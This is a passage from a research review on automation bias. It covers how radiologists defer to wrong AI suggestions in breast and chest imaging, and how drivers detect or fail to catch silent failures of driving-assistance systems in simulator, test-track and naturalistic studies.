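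Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms unaided and read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader catches) fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the AI.

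Eye tracking showed that readers looked slightly less often at these missed cancers, with 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. This drop was small compared with the loss in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it.

Bernstein and colleagues tested both kinds of error with invented AI results. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, half of them from people with lung cancer, and said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, the experimenter announced an AI result of "normal" or "abnormal" for each X-ray. These results were wrong for four patients with cancer and eight healthy patients. The analysis covers five radiologists, because a sixth suspected the study's real purpose.

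The table compares readers' responses to the same images, or in one case the same places on an image, with and without the machine's wrong answer.

| Study | Machine's error | Response measured | Without the machine | With its wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues | Missed cancer | Woman with cancer not recalled | 54% | 79% |
| Taib and colleagues | Missed cancer | Cancer missed | 29% | 61% |
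| Bernstein and colleagues | Missed cancer | No follow-up scan | 3% | 21–33% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | False alarm | Needless follow-up scan | 51% | 81–86% |
| Taib and colleagues | False mark | Healthy woman recalled | 79% | 61% |
| Kim and colleagues, inexperienced | False mark | Any suspicion of an aneurysm | 37% | 77% |
| Kim and colleagues, moderately experienced | False mark | Any suspicion of an aneurysm | 40% | 53% |
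| Kim and colleagues, very experienced | False mark | Any suspicion of an aneurysm | 37% | 37% |

In all three studies that included cancers the machine missed, readers overlooked more of those cancers when they had the machine's answer. The size of the effect is uncertain because Bernstein and colleagues based each of their percentages for these cancers on only 20 readings.

The results for false marks vary much more, and in the study by Taib and colleagues readers did better with the false marks than without them. An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests why. The AI placed three marks on a healthy woman's mammogram, with scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they read the image unaided, but only two did so with the AI. The low scores may have reassured the readers.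 Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used software from the same company and counted a mammogram as positive only if it scored 40 or more, so by their standard the AI's result for this woman was a correct negative.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also show that readers can drop a suspicion when the machine finds nothing wrong. Half the women in their study had cancer, and the AI was set for ordinary screening, where few do. When radiologists reread the mammograms with the AI's help, they cleared 86 per cent of the healthy women, up from 67 per cent, but caught 75 per cent of the cancers, down from 81 per cent. They found 16 cancers they had missed without the AI, but missed 39 they had previously caught.

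The radiologists deferred to the AI selectively. When they changed a reading from positive to negative, it was almost always for a finding they had graded as only mildly suspicious. They withdrew 64 of the 215 mildly suspicious findings from one reader and 97 of the 201 from the other, but almost none of the findings they considered highly suspicious. Between 60 and 70 per cent of the withdrawals were correct. Relying on a machine when unsure is reasonable, but subtle cancers can go undetected if the machine misses them too.

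### Why missed targets are harder to catch

Readers can reject a false mark by inspecting only the marked spot, but to find a missed tumour they have to search the whole image without knowing whether there is anything to find. The letter-search experiments by Matzen and colleagues included both kinds of error. Participants had to check only one letter to reject a false box, but a T without a box could be any of the ten letters in the picture.

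When the mock algorithm put a box around the wrong letter in a picture with no T, participants usually noticed the error. When it missed a T, they found the T less than 70 per cent of the time at every level of algorithm accuracy. Another group, working without boxes, found about 74 per cent of the Ts. That group was less carefully selected, so the comparison probably understates how much the algorithm's misses harmed performance.

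In those tests, the algorithm made several kinds of error. In a later experiment, its errors were all misses for some participants and all false boxes for others, and participants still caught fewer of the misses than of the false boxes. They caught more misses when Matzen and colleagues told them that pictures without a T mattered most, apparently because they then searched the unboxed pictures more thoroughly. Similar changes in emphasis made little difference to how well participants caught false boxes.

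Eye movements in mammography fit this explanation. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists with AI support detected breast cancer more accurately and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This is an efficient way to search if the AI has marked the cancer, but it leaves less time for finding a cancer elsewhere.

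Incomplete searching can't be the only cause. In 2018, Fysh and Bindemann asked people to compare pairs of faces already labeled "same" or "different", much as an officer at a passport gate might check a computer's decision. Across three experiments, people were less accurate when the label was wrong. Both faces were in plain view, so there was nothing to search for, and the label must have affected how people judged what they saw.

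False alarms can also do more harm than misses when checking them takes time from something else. Matzen and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which participants had to track a target while an automated aid monitored another system. They did worse with an aid that often raised false alarms than with one that often missed problems, because every alarm interrupted them, whereas with the aid that missed problems they watched the raw data themselves. A busy radiologist may likewise lose time to false marks that she easily rejects. In the study by Taib and colleagues, readers took a median of 25 seconds over mammograms without marks and 34 seconds over those with four or more.

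Airports accept false alarms in baggage screening because missing a weapon would be much worse. If the results for letters and mammograms also apply to baggage screening, security staff should be better at clearing a harmless bag that the software has flagged than at finding a weapon in a bag it has passed.

### What experience protects against

Experienced readers resisted wrong AI answers better than inexperienced ones in the studies by Dratsch and colleagues and Kim and colleagues. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a similar difference, with accuracy falling by 9.6 per cent among radiography students and by 4.3 per cent among qualified radiographers when the AI was wrong. Yet the readers in the study by Taib and colleagues, who had a median of 14 years' experience, missed about twice as many cancers when the AI had missed them too.

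The type of error may account for some of the difference. Dratsch and colleagues found a significant difference in bias between inexperienced and more experienced radiologists when the suggested grade was too high. The aneurysm study tested only false marks. In both cases an experienced reader can look at the suspicious spot and recognise it as harmless. Experience helps less if the machine misses an abnormality and the reader never looks there. No study here compares novices and specialists on both types of error with the same images, so this explanation is a conjecture.

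Experience doesn't seem to predict who benefits from AI overall. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimates. Some improved with the AI and others got worse. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict who improved.

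This is consistent with the idea that experts are harder to mislead. An expert who pays little attention to the machine loses less from its errors but also gains less from its correct answers. In the aneurysm study, the trainees had the largest gain and the largest loss. The net effect on a reader depends on how often the machine is wrong. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found several studies in which less experienced readers benefited more from AI, but many of these had only one reader at a given level of experience.

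The quality of the AI's answers mattered more than the radiologist's background. Yu and colleagues measured errors on a scale of 0 to 100. When the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the truth, it improved the radiologists' estimates by an average of 0.7 points. When the AI was off by more than 80 points, it made their estimates worse by an average of 16.8 points. One would hope that radiologists would notice errors that large. These errors were rare, and this group contained only 371 of the radiologists' estimates, compared with about 176,000 in the other.

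One result from Yu and colleagues conflicts with the finding that misses are more dangerous than false marks. For errors of the same size, radiologists did better when the AI's estimate was too low than when it was too high. If radiologists tend to overestimate probabilities, a low estimate may help correct for that. Yu and colleagues warn that several factors affected the result and that it doesn't show how radiologists use the AI's advice.

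An earlier analysis suggested that CAD is most likely to hinder the best readers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the British trial of 50 film readers, which had found no significant average effect of CAD. They scored each reader's skill as the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy women recalled. Among the 44 less skilled readers, CAD raised sensitivity for easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. Among the six most skilled, it lowered sensitivity for difficult cancers by 14.5 points.

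These six readers may have looked skilled partly by luck. The researchers ranked readers by their unaided results, then used the same results as the baseline for judging CAD. Anyone who happened to have a good unaided session would therefore look skilled and seem to get worse with CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this probably had little effect, but Yu and colleagues showed that such a comparison can mislead. In their study, less accurate radiologists appeared to gain significantly more from AI when skill and benefit were measured on the same cases, but there was no significant relationship when they were measured on separate cases.

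### An independent look and a general distrust

A reader who forms an opinion before seeing the machine's answer has something to compare it with. In the opinion piece *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane calls this the easiest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. But it does not always work. Alberdi and colleagues told their readers to examine the films before the CAD output, and the readers still did badly on the cancers that CAD had missed. In the aneurysm study, the specialists were told to examine the marks first, and they still resisted the false ones. Neither study compared the two orders directly, but other experiments have.

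Distrusting the AI in general may also protect readers from its wrong answers. The qualified radiographers lost less accuracy to wrong AI answers than the students did, and they also trusted the AI less. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a mild warning about CAD's weaknesses had no effect, but a stronger warning with more detailed instructions made participants less likely to over-rely on CAD.

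Knowing how often a machine is wrong seems more useful than simply distrusting it. When Matzen and colleagues' algorithm was right only half the time, participants who judged its accuracy correctly gave the right answer on 85 per cent of its errors, compared with 78.5 per cent for those who underestimated it and 67 per cent for those who overestimated it. But participants who searched more carefully may also have estimated its accuracy better, so knowing the accuracy may not have been what helped them.

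To intervene selectively, a reader must know which answers to distrust. Reader studies usually record the final diagnosis, and sometimes the reader's confidence in it, rather than her estimate of the chance that the machine is wrong on that image. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* comes closer by testing how well people judge the chance of cancer from a CAD result. People did this poorly when they had only probabilities to go on, and their errors were not fully explained by the common mistake of ignoring how rare a disease is.

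Several readers disagreeing with the AI may be a better sign of an error than one reader's doubt. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested a tool on X-rays of children with a disease that makes bones brittle. At least five radiologists disagreed with the AI on 86 occasions, and they were right on 76 of them. Most of the AI errors they rejected were missed fractures, so skilled readers can catch misses. But the figure does not include errors that most of the radiologists accepted. The AI also made the radiologists' readings more alike, which could make a second reader less useful as an independent check.

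### Recognising an error and following it anyway

Some readers follow the machine's suggestion even when they think it is probably wrong. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's marks for legal reasons, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Bernstein and colleagues found some evidence of this in readers' decisions. When the AI wrongly reported an abnormality, radiologists recommended a needless scan in 86 per cent of cases if they believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in 80.5 per cent if they believed it would be deleted.

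Trainees showed a similar split between judgement and action in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging simulation. In 19.4 per cent of cases where they graded the image correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed their plan for the patient to match the AI. The grades alone would have suggested that they had resisted the AI in these cases. The reverse, a wrong grade with the right plan, occurred in only 4.3 per cent of evaluations.

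Readers who change their answer after seeing the AI's aren't always showing automation bias. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainees why they had changed their readings. When they changed a grade, the reasons were split fairly evenly between the AI showing them something they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than their first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI, though a matching answer from the AI gives a reader no new evidence from the image.

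*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, which they believed came from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general habit of taking advice when unsure, whatever its source.

Almost all these experiments used recorded images that readers could examine for as long as they liked. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that no comparable experiment has exposed sonographers to deliberately wrong suggestions during a live ultrasound scan, when the image changes as they move the probe. A sonographer who accepts a false all-clear may move on before recording the view that would have revealed the mistake.

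## Simulator and test-track experiments with drivers

Drivers may have only seconds to respond, so researchers measure when drivers act as well as what they decide. Most of these experiments take place in simulators, and some on closed tracks.

In a takeover-request experiment, the car sounds an alarm or displays a message, and the driver then has a set number of seconds, called the time budget, before the car hits something or stops steering. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a typical experiment in a Delft simulator. Drivers did a memory task while the car drove itself, and the experimenters told them to drop the task and take over as soon as they received a request. The request came seven seconds before they would have reached a collision on the road ahead. Each driver did this nine times.

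In a silent-failure experiment, the automation stays on without issuing a takeover request, so the driver has to notice the failure unaided. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a simulated car that overtakes slower traffic on a two-lane road while other vehicles approach. The system fails to detect a motorcyclist and steers across his path, and the car and motorcycle collide unless the driver intervenes.

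Only silent failures, those without an alarm, test whether drivers can foresee or detect an error. A driver can respond to an alarm without knowing what the car can and cannot do. An alarm also requires the car to detect its own difficulty, which happened too late or not at all in the poor-visibility crashes that NHTSA examined.

### How long a takeover takes

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It measured takeover time from the request to take over, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies' 520 average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Only 34 of the 520 came from conditions without a request, so the mean mostly describes how fast drivers respond to requests.

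Drivers take much longer to resume control when nothing is urgent. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to read a newspaper or monitor the system, then prompted them to resume control in ordinary motorway conditions. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At the simulated speed of 70 mph, a car travels about 60 to 800 metres in that time.

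Much of this variation reflects what drivers choose to do. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the ability to take over quickly from the motivation to do so, because a driver with time to spare may check her mirrors or adjust her seat first. The table gives average differences between conditions compared within the same study. The rows for closed eyes and predictable requests are each based on five or fewer studies.

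| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request instead of no request | −0.58 s |
| Request that drivers could see coming | −0.54 s |

Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age, although some studies compared people in their twenties with people of about 70. They suggest that older drivers may make up for slower reactions by being cautious and taking over sooner. This weakens the injury lawyer Brian White's argument that older owners are a poor backup for the car because they react slowly. But most of these studies gave drivers an alarm, and Zhang and colleagues recommend testing people over 80.

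### Why a fast response can be dangerous

The shortest takeover times tend to come from the most dangerous situations, because a driver with little time must respond quickly or crash. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers with short time budgets or a heavy mental load responded fast but braked or steered violently. A driver who swerves without checking the next lane will have a shorter takeover time than one who looks first. Eriksson warns that a lead time of about seven seconds, which some studies of emergencies have used, could also make drivers swerve, brake harshly or change lanes suddenly in routine handovers.

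Average response times can also mislead, because collisions come from the slowest responses and studies usually exclude drivers who never respond. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, instead modelled the variation within and between drivers. They staged steering failures without a warning and found that how quickly drivers responded depended on how severe the failure was and how much mental work they were doing. Their model predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

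### Crashing with eyes on the obstacle

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested 106 drivers in three test-track experiments. The best-known result comes from 76 of them, whose responses Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues later analysed in more detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021). Each driver supervised a Volvo for 30 minutes as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation, which worked almost perfectly.

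The car ahead then changed lanes abruptly, revealing either a rubbish bag or a balloon made to look like a stationary car, about 60 metres or three seconds away. Drivers could have seen the object eight seconds earlier from the top of a rise, before the car ahead hid it again. The Volvo neither slowed down nor gave a warning, so the driver had to steer or brake.

Sixteen drivers had read about the system, and the other 60 had attended classroom training. The experimenters had told them all to supervise continuously and intervene whenever necessary, for example if there was an object in the lane. Drivers who looked away for too long or too often received reminders to watch the road. Thirty drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, with reminders if they let go for more than five seconds.

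Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it. None of the 21 braked, and about half never began to steer. They included nine of the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel and 12 of the other 46. Drivers hit the car about as often as the bag (27 and 28 per cent), so they probably weren't just deciding that a bag was harmless.

According to Victor and colleagues, the drivers who crashed saw the object but did not understand that they needed to act, because they thought the car would. Afterwards, 95 per cent of them said they had expected the car to do something, despite what the experimenters had told them.

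The timing of the drivers' responses supports this account. After the event, 46 drivers reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle and 26 reported low trust. Both groups first showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object. But the median low-trust driver began steering 1.9 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.1 seconds for the median high-trust driver. All 21 crashes were in the high-trust group. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers who expect the car to respond let an obstacle grow larger in their view before they react.

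However, the drivers rated their trust only after they knew whether they had crashed, and those who had crashed had a reason to say they had trusted the car. Complacency may also have contributed. Seventy per cent of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the previous half hour, although they were looking at the object when they hit it.

The low-trust group may have achieved its perfect record by being ready to take over in any situation, rather than by predicting which obstacles the car would miss. To tell the difference, the experimenters would also have needed to count how often drivers intervened for obstacles the car could handle. General caution is harder to keep up on a daily commute than on a test track, where it may be good enough.

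*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a more recent simulator study, also found that automation delayed drivers' actions more clearly than their attention. Drivers began their first relevant manoeuvre later with Level 2 assistance than when they drove themselves, and came closer to a collision. The time at which they first looked at a hazard differed significantly in only one type of event, and the researchers suspect that this difference was due to chance.

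### Telling drivers about a system's limits

If wrong expectations cause crashes, a better description of the system might prevent them. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, tested this for NHTSA with 96 drivers and a modified Infiniti. They set the car's steering assistance to high or low capability and gave each driver a description that either matched the setting or misstated it. The two descriptions differed only slightly: according to one, the system might have difficulty with motorway curves, and according to the other, it would handle most of them and drivers might need to intervene "in rare circumstances".

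Participants drove on public roads for about 45 minutes and then did 12 runs on a test track, texting or watching a video during some of those runs. On the seventh run, the car either drifted over the lane marking or came upon a slow vehicle that another car had blocked from view, and it gave no alert.

On public roads, the flattering description roughly tripled the odds that a driver had her hands off the wheel most of the time, compared with the cautious description, whatever the car's real capability. The estimate is imprecise, and the true odds ratio could be anywhere from about one to nine. The same difference appeared on the track just before the surprise.

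The description had no measurable effect on how quickly the emergency was resolved. Thirteen drivers had not reacted after six seconds, when the experimenter stepped in. But the slow vehicle was a poor test of error detection, because the car's adaptive cruise control could brake for it. Several drivers left the braking to the cruise control, and some of them may have correctly predicted that its braking would be enough. The response times therefore don't distinguish drivers who missed the danger from those who judged the car correctly.

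Accurate information may not help if a driver cannot use it in time. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 32 people in a simulator experienced phantom braking, in which the emergency braking system stops the car for no reason. A driver can cancel it by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of the 32 failed to do so. Half the participants had received the kind of information found in real car manuals. Even if all 16 people without it failed, at least nine of the 16 who had it failed too.

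In the same study's other scenario, the system reached its limit in a bend, and every driver ended up in the oncoming lane. Part of the drivers' delay in responding was the time they took to put their hands back on the wheel.

### Letting drivers meet the limits

Experiencing a failure seems to change drivers' behaviour more than being told about one. After the surprise in the experiment by Russell and colleagues, drivers were less likely to take their hands off the wheel and spent less time looking away from the road, especially when they had a video to watch. Their behaviour changed even though the experimenters had told them no more surprises were planned. Their stated trust in the car did not fall significantly, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the change.

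*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tracked the effect of experience over several days. Across two studies, 45 participants each drove the same simulated city commute five times, a day or two apart, and faced a silent failure at the end. In one study, the system had worked flawlessly until then. In the other, it had sometimes reached a limit, prompted the driver to take over and switched itself off four seconds later.

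Before the experiment, Nkusi and colleagues thought that the announced limits might either help, by reminding drivers that the system was fallible, or harm, by teaching them to wait for a warning that would not come if the system failed silently. Drivers who had met limits monitored the road better than those who had not, and intervened better when the system failed. The two groups took part in separate studies, though, so other differences between them may have contributed.

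Many drivers in these studies still responded dangerously to the silent failure, even though the simulated car tracked their gaze and warned them if they looked away from the road for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in any thirty. Such a system, like the reminders on the Volvo track, can keep drivers' eyes on the road, but it cannot check whether they understand that the car is about to make a mistake.

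None of these experiments asked drivers to predict which situations the car would handle. People who had practised with the visual question-answering model learned to predict many of its failures, but they had 50 examples of a single question. A driver who has encountered two or three of the car's limits may have learned only to be more careful.

### Showing drivers what the car sees

A display could help with a particular error by revealing that the car has missed something. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) divided 48 drivers in a simulator into four groups. One group saw coloured boxes projected onto the road view around the objects the system had detected, another saw the car's planned path as a green line, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Each driver faced six silent failures. If the system missed a pedestrian, drivers with the first display would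 see no box around him, and drivers with the second could see the green line run through him.

Wang and colleagues' analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by improving situation awareness, a driver's grasp of what is around her and what will happen next. The boxes increased awareness the most, while the planned path increased trust the most. More trust may not help in a silent failure, since every driver who crashed on the Volvo track reported high trust.

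The boxes also make errors hard to spot, because the driver has to notice that one is missing, much as a radiologist has to find a tumour that the software has not marked. A planned path that crosses a pedestrian is easier to spot, because the driver can see the sign of the error on the road. Three of the six hazards were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle, and in those cases the driver could not have learned anything from a missing box until the hazard came into view.

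The simulated display was probably more informative than a real one would be. The boxes were present when the system was working normally, so a missing box was a good sign of a failure. On a real road, boxes might also flicker or disappear around objects that the car would still avoid, and a driver who reacted every time would raise many false alarms. Participants experienced six failures in one experiment, which gave them good reason to keep checking the display.

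Wang and colleagues left out numerical confidence scores because they feared overloading drivers. Other designers have built displays that show the system's confidence, but a score attached to each detected object can't reveal an object the system has missed. An overall indication of low confidence in fog or glare could be more useful, because the driver could take over before an error occurred. It would work only if the software could detect that its camera images were poor.

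### Risk, routine and rare failures

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled used a real car. They warn that drivers may feel little danger in a simulator and so have less reason to hurry, which would make takeovers look slower than they are on the road. They expect simulators to show which conditions slow drivers down more reliably than they show exactly how many seconds a takeover takes.

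A test track feels more real than a simulator, but it can also distort how drivers behave. The Volvo drivers met no traffic except the car ahead and had a test leader in the back seat. Knowing they were in a study may have made them more alert, or slower to react because they assumed nobody would let them hit a dangerous obstacle. The 28 per cent figure shows that a driver can watch an obstacle approach and still fail to act, but it isn't an estimate of how often this happens on the road.

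The experiments are also too short to reproduce the habits of a driver whose car has worked well for a year. The Volvo drivers had half an hour of reliable automation, and Nkusi and colleagues' participants had about two hours spread over five drives. In *How Can I Trust You?*, a simulator experiment on early and late failures, each drive lasted about 15 minutes. Trust in the steering assistance rose over the few hours that Russell and colleagues' participants spent with it, and it might rise further with months of use. But a long-term owner also has more chances to learn where her car's automation works poorly. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues say in *Automation Aftereffects* that it is unknown how far simulator findings on such aftereffects, which include the clumsier driving that can follow a takeover, apply to real driving.

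In 92 of the pooled studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, often with several takeovers each. People respond about a second faster the second time, so the average of 2.72 seconds partly reflects drivers who had just practised. A driver whose car fails for the first time in years has had no such practice, and at 100 km/h the car travels another 28 metres in an extra second.

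Rare failures are almost impossible to stage realistically. The Volvo drivers met their obstacle after at most 35 kilometres. If drivers had to intervene only once in 5,000 miles, each participant would have to drive for about 115 hours at the Volvo drivers' speed to encounter one failure. Researchers can instead record large numbers of people driving their own cars, but Wang and Zhou (2026) point out in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* that many everyday takeovers have no request from which to time the driver's response.

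## Takeovers and crashes on public roads

Wang and Zhou collected recordings of 16,446 everyday takeovers from 364 drivers and 99 car models. The recordings come from openpilot, software that can control a car or log what happens while the manufacturer's own assistance system controls it. Manufacturers' systems were in use in about two-thirds of the clips. Each clip covers the ten seconds before the assistance switched off and the ten seconds after. It combines video of the road with the car's speed, pedal and steering signals, and distance from the vehicle ahead.

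In most of the clips, the driver had an obvious reason to take over. Reviewers set aside about 10,000 clips in which the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light or sign, or in which the situation was unclear. That left 6,206 takeovers in which the car was keeping to its lane or following another vehicle. The sorting involved some judgement. When the team relabelled 325 clips without looking at the first labels, the two sets agreed 79 per cent of the time.

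The clips that the reviewers set aside probably include some of the clearest cases of anticipation. About 3,000 of these clips show drivers stopping or slowing for lights and signs. A driver whose car does not respond to traffic lights knows that it will not stop at a red one, so she takes over before it can fail. But it is much easier to predict that a system will not do something it was not designed to do than to predict that a camera will miss a kind of vehicle it usually detects. The remaining 6,206 takeovers are where to look for evidence that drivers can anticipate such misses.

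### Who acted first

In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to brake or steer while the assistance was still on. In many cars, pressing the brake switches the assistance off, so the press has to come first, and this order alone does not show that the driver saw trouble coming. The median lead was 0.08 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels a little over two metres. Wang and Zhou caution that the order of events depends partly on each system's rules for switching off.

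The other third of these takeovers doesn't show a lack of foresight either. A driver who sees roadworks far ahead can cancel the assistance with a button and brake a few seconds later. The log would show the assistance going off before she acted, just as it would if the system had switched off on its own and she had then reacted. To measure anticipation, a researcher would need to know when the car's error would have become visible and whether the driver acted before then, not just when the assistance switched off.

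### A car that closes in too fast

The car's behaviour just before a takeover is more informative than the order of the signals. Wang and Zhou studied looming, the speed at which a car is closing on the vehicle ahead divided by the gap between them. A car 40 metres behind another and closing at 4 metres per second has a looming of 0.1 per second, and the two would collide in ten seconds if neither changed speed. This time to collision is one divided by the looming.

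To find out how people respond to looming, Wang and Zhou took 822 cases in which the driver took over and then followed the same vehicle for at least five seconds. They fitted a standard formula to the braking:

braking = 3.21 × *v*⁰·⁷⁴ × *s*⁻⁰·²² × looming

Here *v* is the car's speed in metres per second and *s* is the gap in metres. For the example car, travelling at 90 km/h, the formula gives about 1.5 metres per second squared, which is gentle braking. The real calculation also allows for a short delay.

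They then used the car's actual speed and gap before the takeover to calculate how a driver who followed the formula would have behaved over the next second, and compared the result with what the assisted car did. If looming was faster in the assisted car than it would have been for the formula's driver, they called the difference excess looming. For each 0.01 per second of excess, the odds that the assistance would switch off in the next quarter of a second were about 20 per cent higher. At a gap of 40 metres, an excess of 0.01 per second means the assisted car is closing about 0.4 metres per second faster than the formula's driver would.

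Drivers are therefore more likely to take over when the car brakes later or more weakly than people do, so their takeovers respond to a real difference in how it brakes. But this fits error detection better than anticipation, because by then the driver can already see that the car isn't slowing as she would. The braking may not even be an error, since a car that always brakes late but always stops in time would produce excess looming on every approach. Its driver would be judging it by her own habits, much as participants in the classifier experiments seem to have predicted the machine's label by naming the picture themselves.

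Drivers also tolerated a lot of excess looming. It was present in 79 per cent of the quarter-second intervals in the main analysis, but only 308 of about 17,000 intervals ended with the assistance turning off. Adding excess looming to a model based on speed, closing speed and looming improved its predictions only slightly. Given one interval that ended in a switch-off and one that did not, the simpler model ranked them correctly 75.6 per cent of the time, compared with 76.5 per cent for the model with excess looming.

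### Margins that shrink after the driver steps in

In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had been at any point in the previous five. A conflict counted as resolved when the car stopped closing in or the time to collision returned to its earlier level. The median conflict took about two seconds to resolve, and about a quarter had not resolved after five seconds.

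Time to collision can keep falling after a driver starts to brake, so these results do not show that most of these drivers acted too late or made things worse. If the closing speed stays the same, the time to collision falls by one second every second. It starts to rise only when the driver's deceleration relative to the car ahead exceeds the closing speed squared divided by the gap. A driver 40 metres behind another car and closing at 10 metres per second must slow, relative to that car, at more than 2.5 metres per second squared before the time to collision rises. The driver needs a moment to press the pedal that far, and the brakes need a moment to respond. Wang and Zhou also point out that nobody knows how these approaches would have ended with the assistance still on.

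The 2,031 cases exclude any driver who foresaw the trouble and took over before the car began to close in. The drivers included intervened during an approach, and for most of them the danger was still growing when they did. A warning system or an automatic brake could therefore still be useful after a driver has taken control.

Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 takeovers with signs of danger, such as very hard braking or less than two seconds to a collision. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. Sharp bends accounted for 122, and sudden cut-ins by another vehicle for 82. A driver could learn to expect trouble at sharp bends, but could hardly learn to expect a particular cut-in.

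In 97 of the rapid approaches, a vehicle clearly visible in the video was missing from the recorded signals, appeared in them late or did not match them. These look like the missed objects that a supervising driver most needs to catch. But the recordings don't include the internal workings of the factory systems, so the car may have detected a vehicle that the recorded signals left out. Wang and Zhou do not attribute these cases to any particular sensor or controller.

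### What drivers say about their own takeovers

Interviews give the best evidence of why drivers take over, because logs don't record their reasons. Nordhoff asked 103 Tesla users when and why they switched off Autopilot, Tesla's older system for keeping a car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead, or Full Self-Driving Beta, which was then on trial for town streets. Users mentioned actual or expected failure of the system 138 times. Only a broad group of turning manoeuvres (186 mentions) and objects and events on the road (149) came up more often.

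These figures are counts of mentions, not of people or takeovers. A program counted each place in the transcripts where a word for the reason came within ten words of a word for disengaging, so one talkative driver could supply many mentions. The categories also overlap, so someone who takes over before a junction because she expects the car to turn badly could count under turning or under failure.

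Some interviewees predicted specific errors, and at least one prediction came true. A driver was waiting to turn right with Full Self-Driving on while a woman stood at the crossing. The driver expected the car to drive toward her, and it did when the light turned green.

Most drivers never learn so clearly whether the car would have corrected itself, because they take over first. One driver, who took over within half a second of what looked like a head-on collision, thought the car would probably have corrected itself but did not want to wait to find out.

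Drivers learned more when they let a minor error happen. One interviewee went through junctions with the system on, noted where it hesitated and got ready to take over there the next time. Another took over on sharp bends because Autopilot had not steered enough on them in the past. These drivers expected failures in particular places or manoeuvres, which is much more useful for supervision than a general unease. A third driver kept the car "on a very short leash" on unfamiliar roads, which is sensible without such knowledge.

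Many takeovers had nothing to do with a predicted failure. Interviewees switched the system off because they were in a hurry, enjoyed driving, had a nervous passenger or did not want to annoy the people behind. One turned it off when a woman was standing at a corner with her dog, for fear of making an embarrassing turn in front of her. Treating every logged takeover as a suspected error will therefore overstate how often drivers suspect one.

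Nordhoff did not check whether the interviewees had identified their reasons correctly. They were also unusual drivers. They volunteered through online groups for Tesla owners, and 91 per cent were men and 30 per cent were engineers. People who join such groups probably know more about the software's weaknesses than the average buyer, but they may also be more willing to test its limits.

### Readier with the less trusted system

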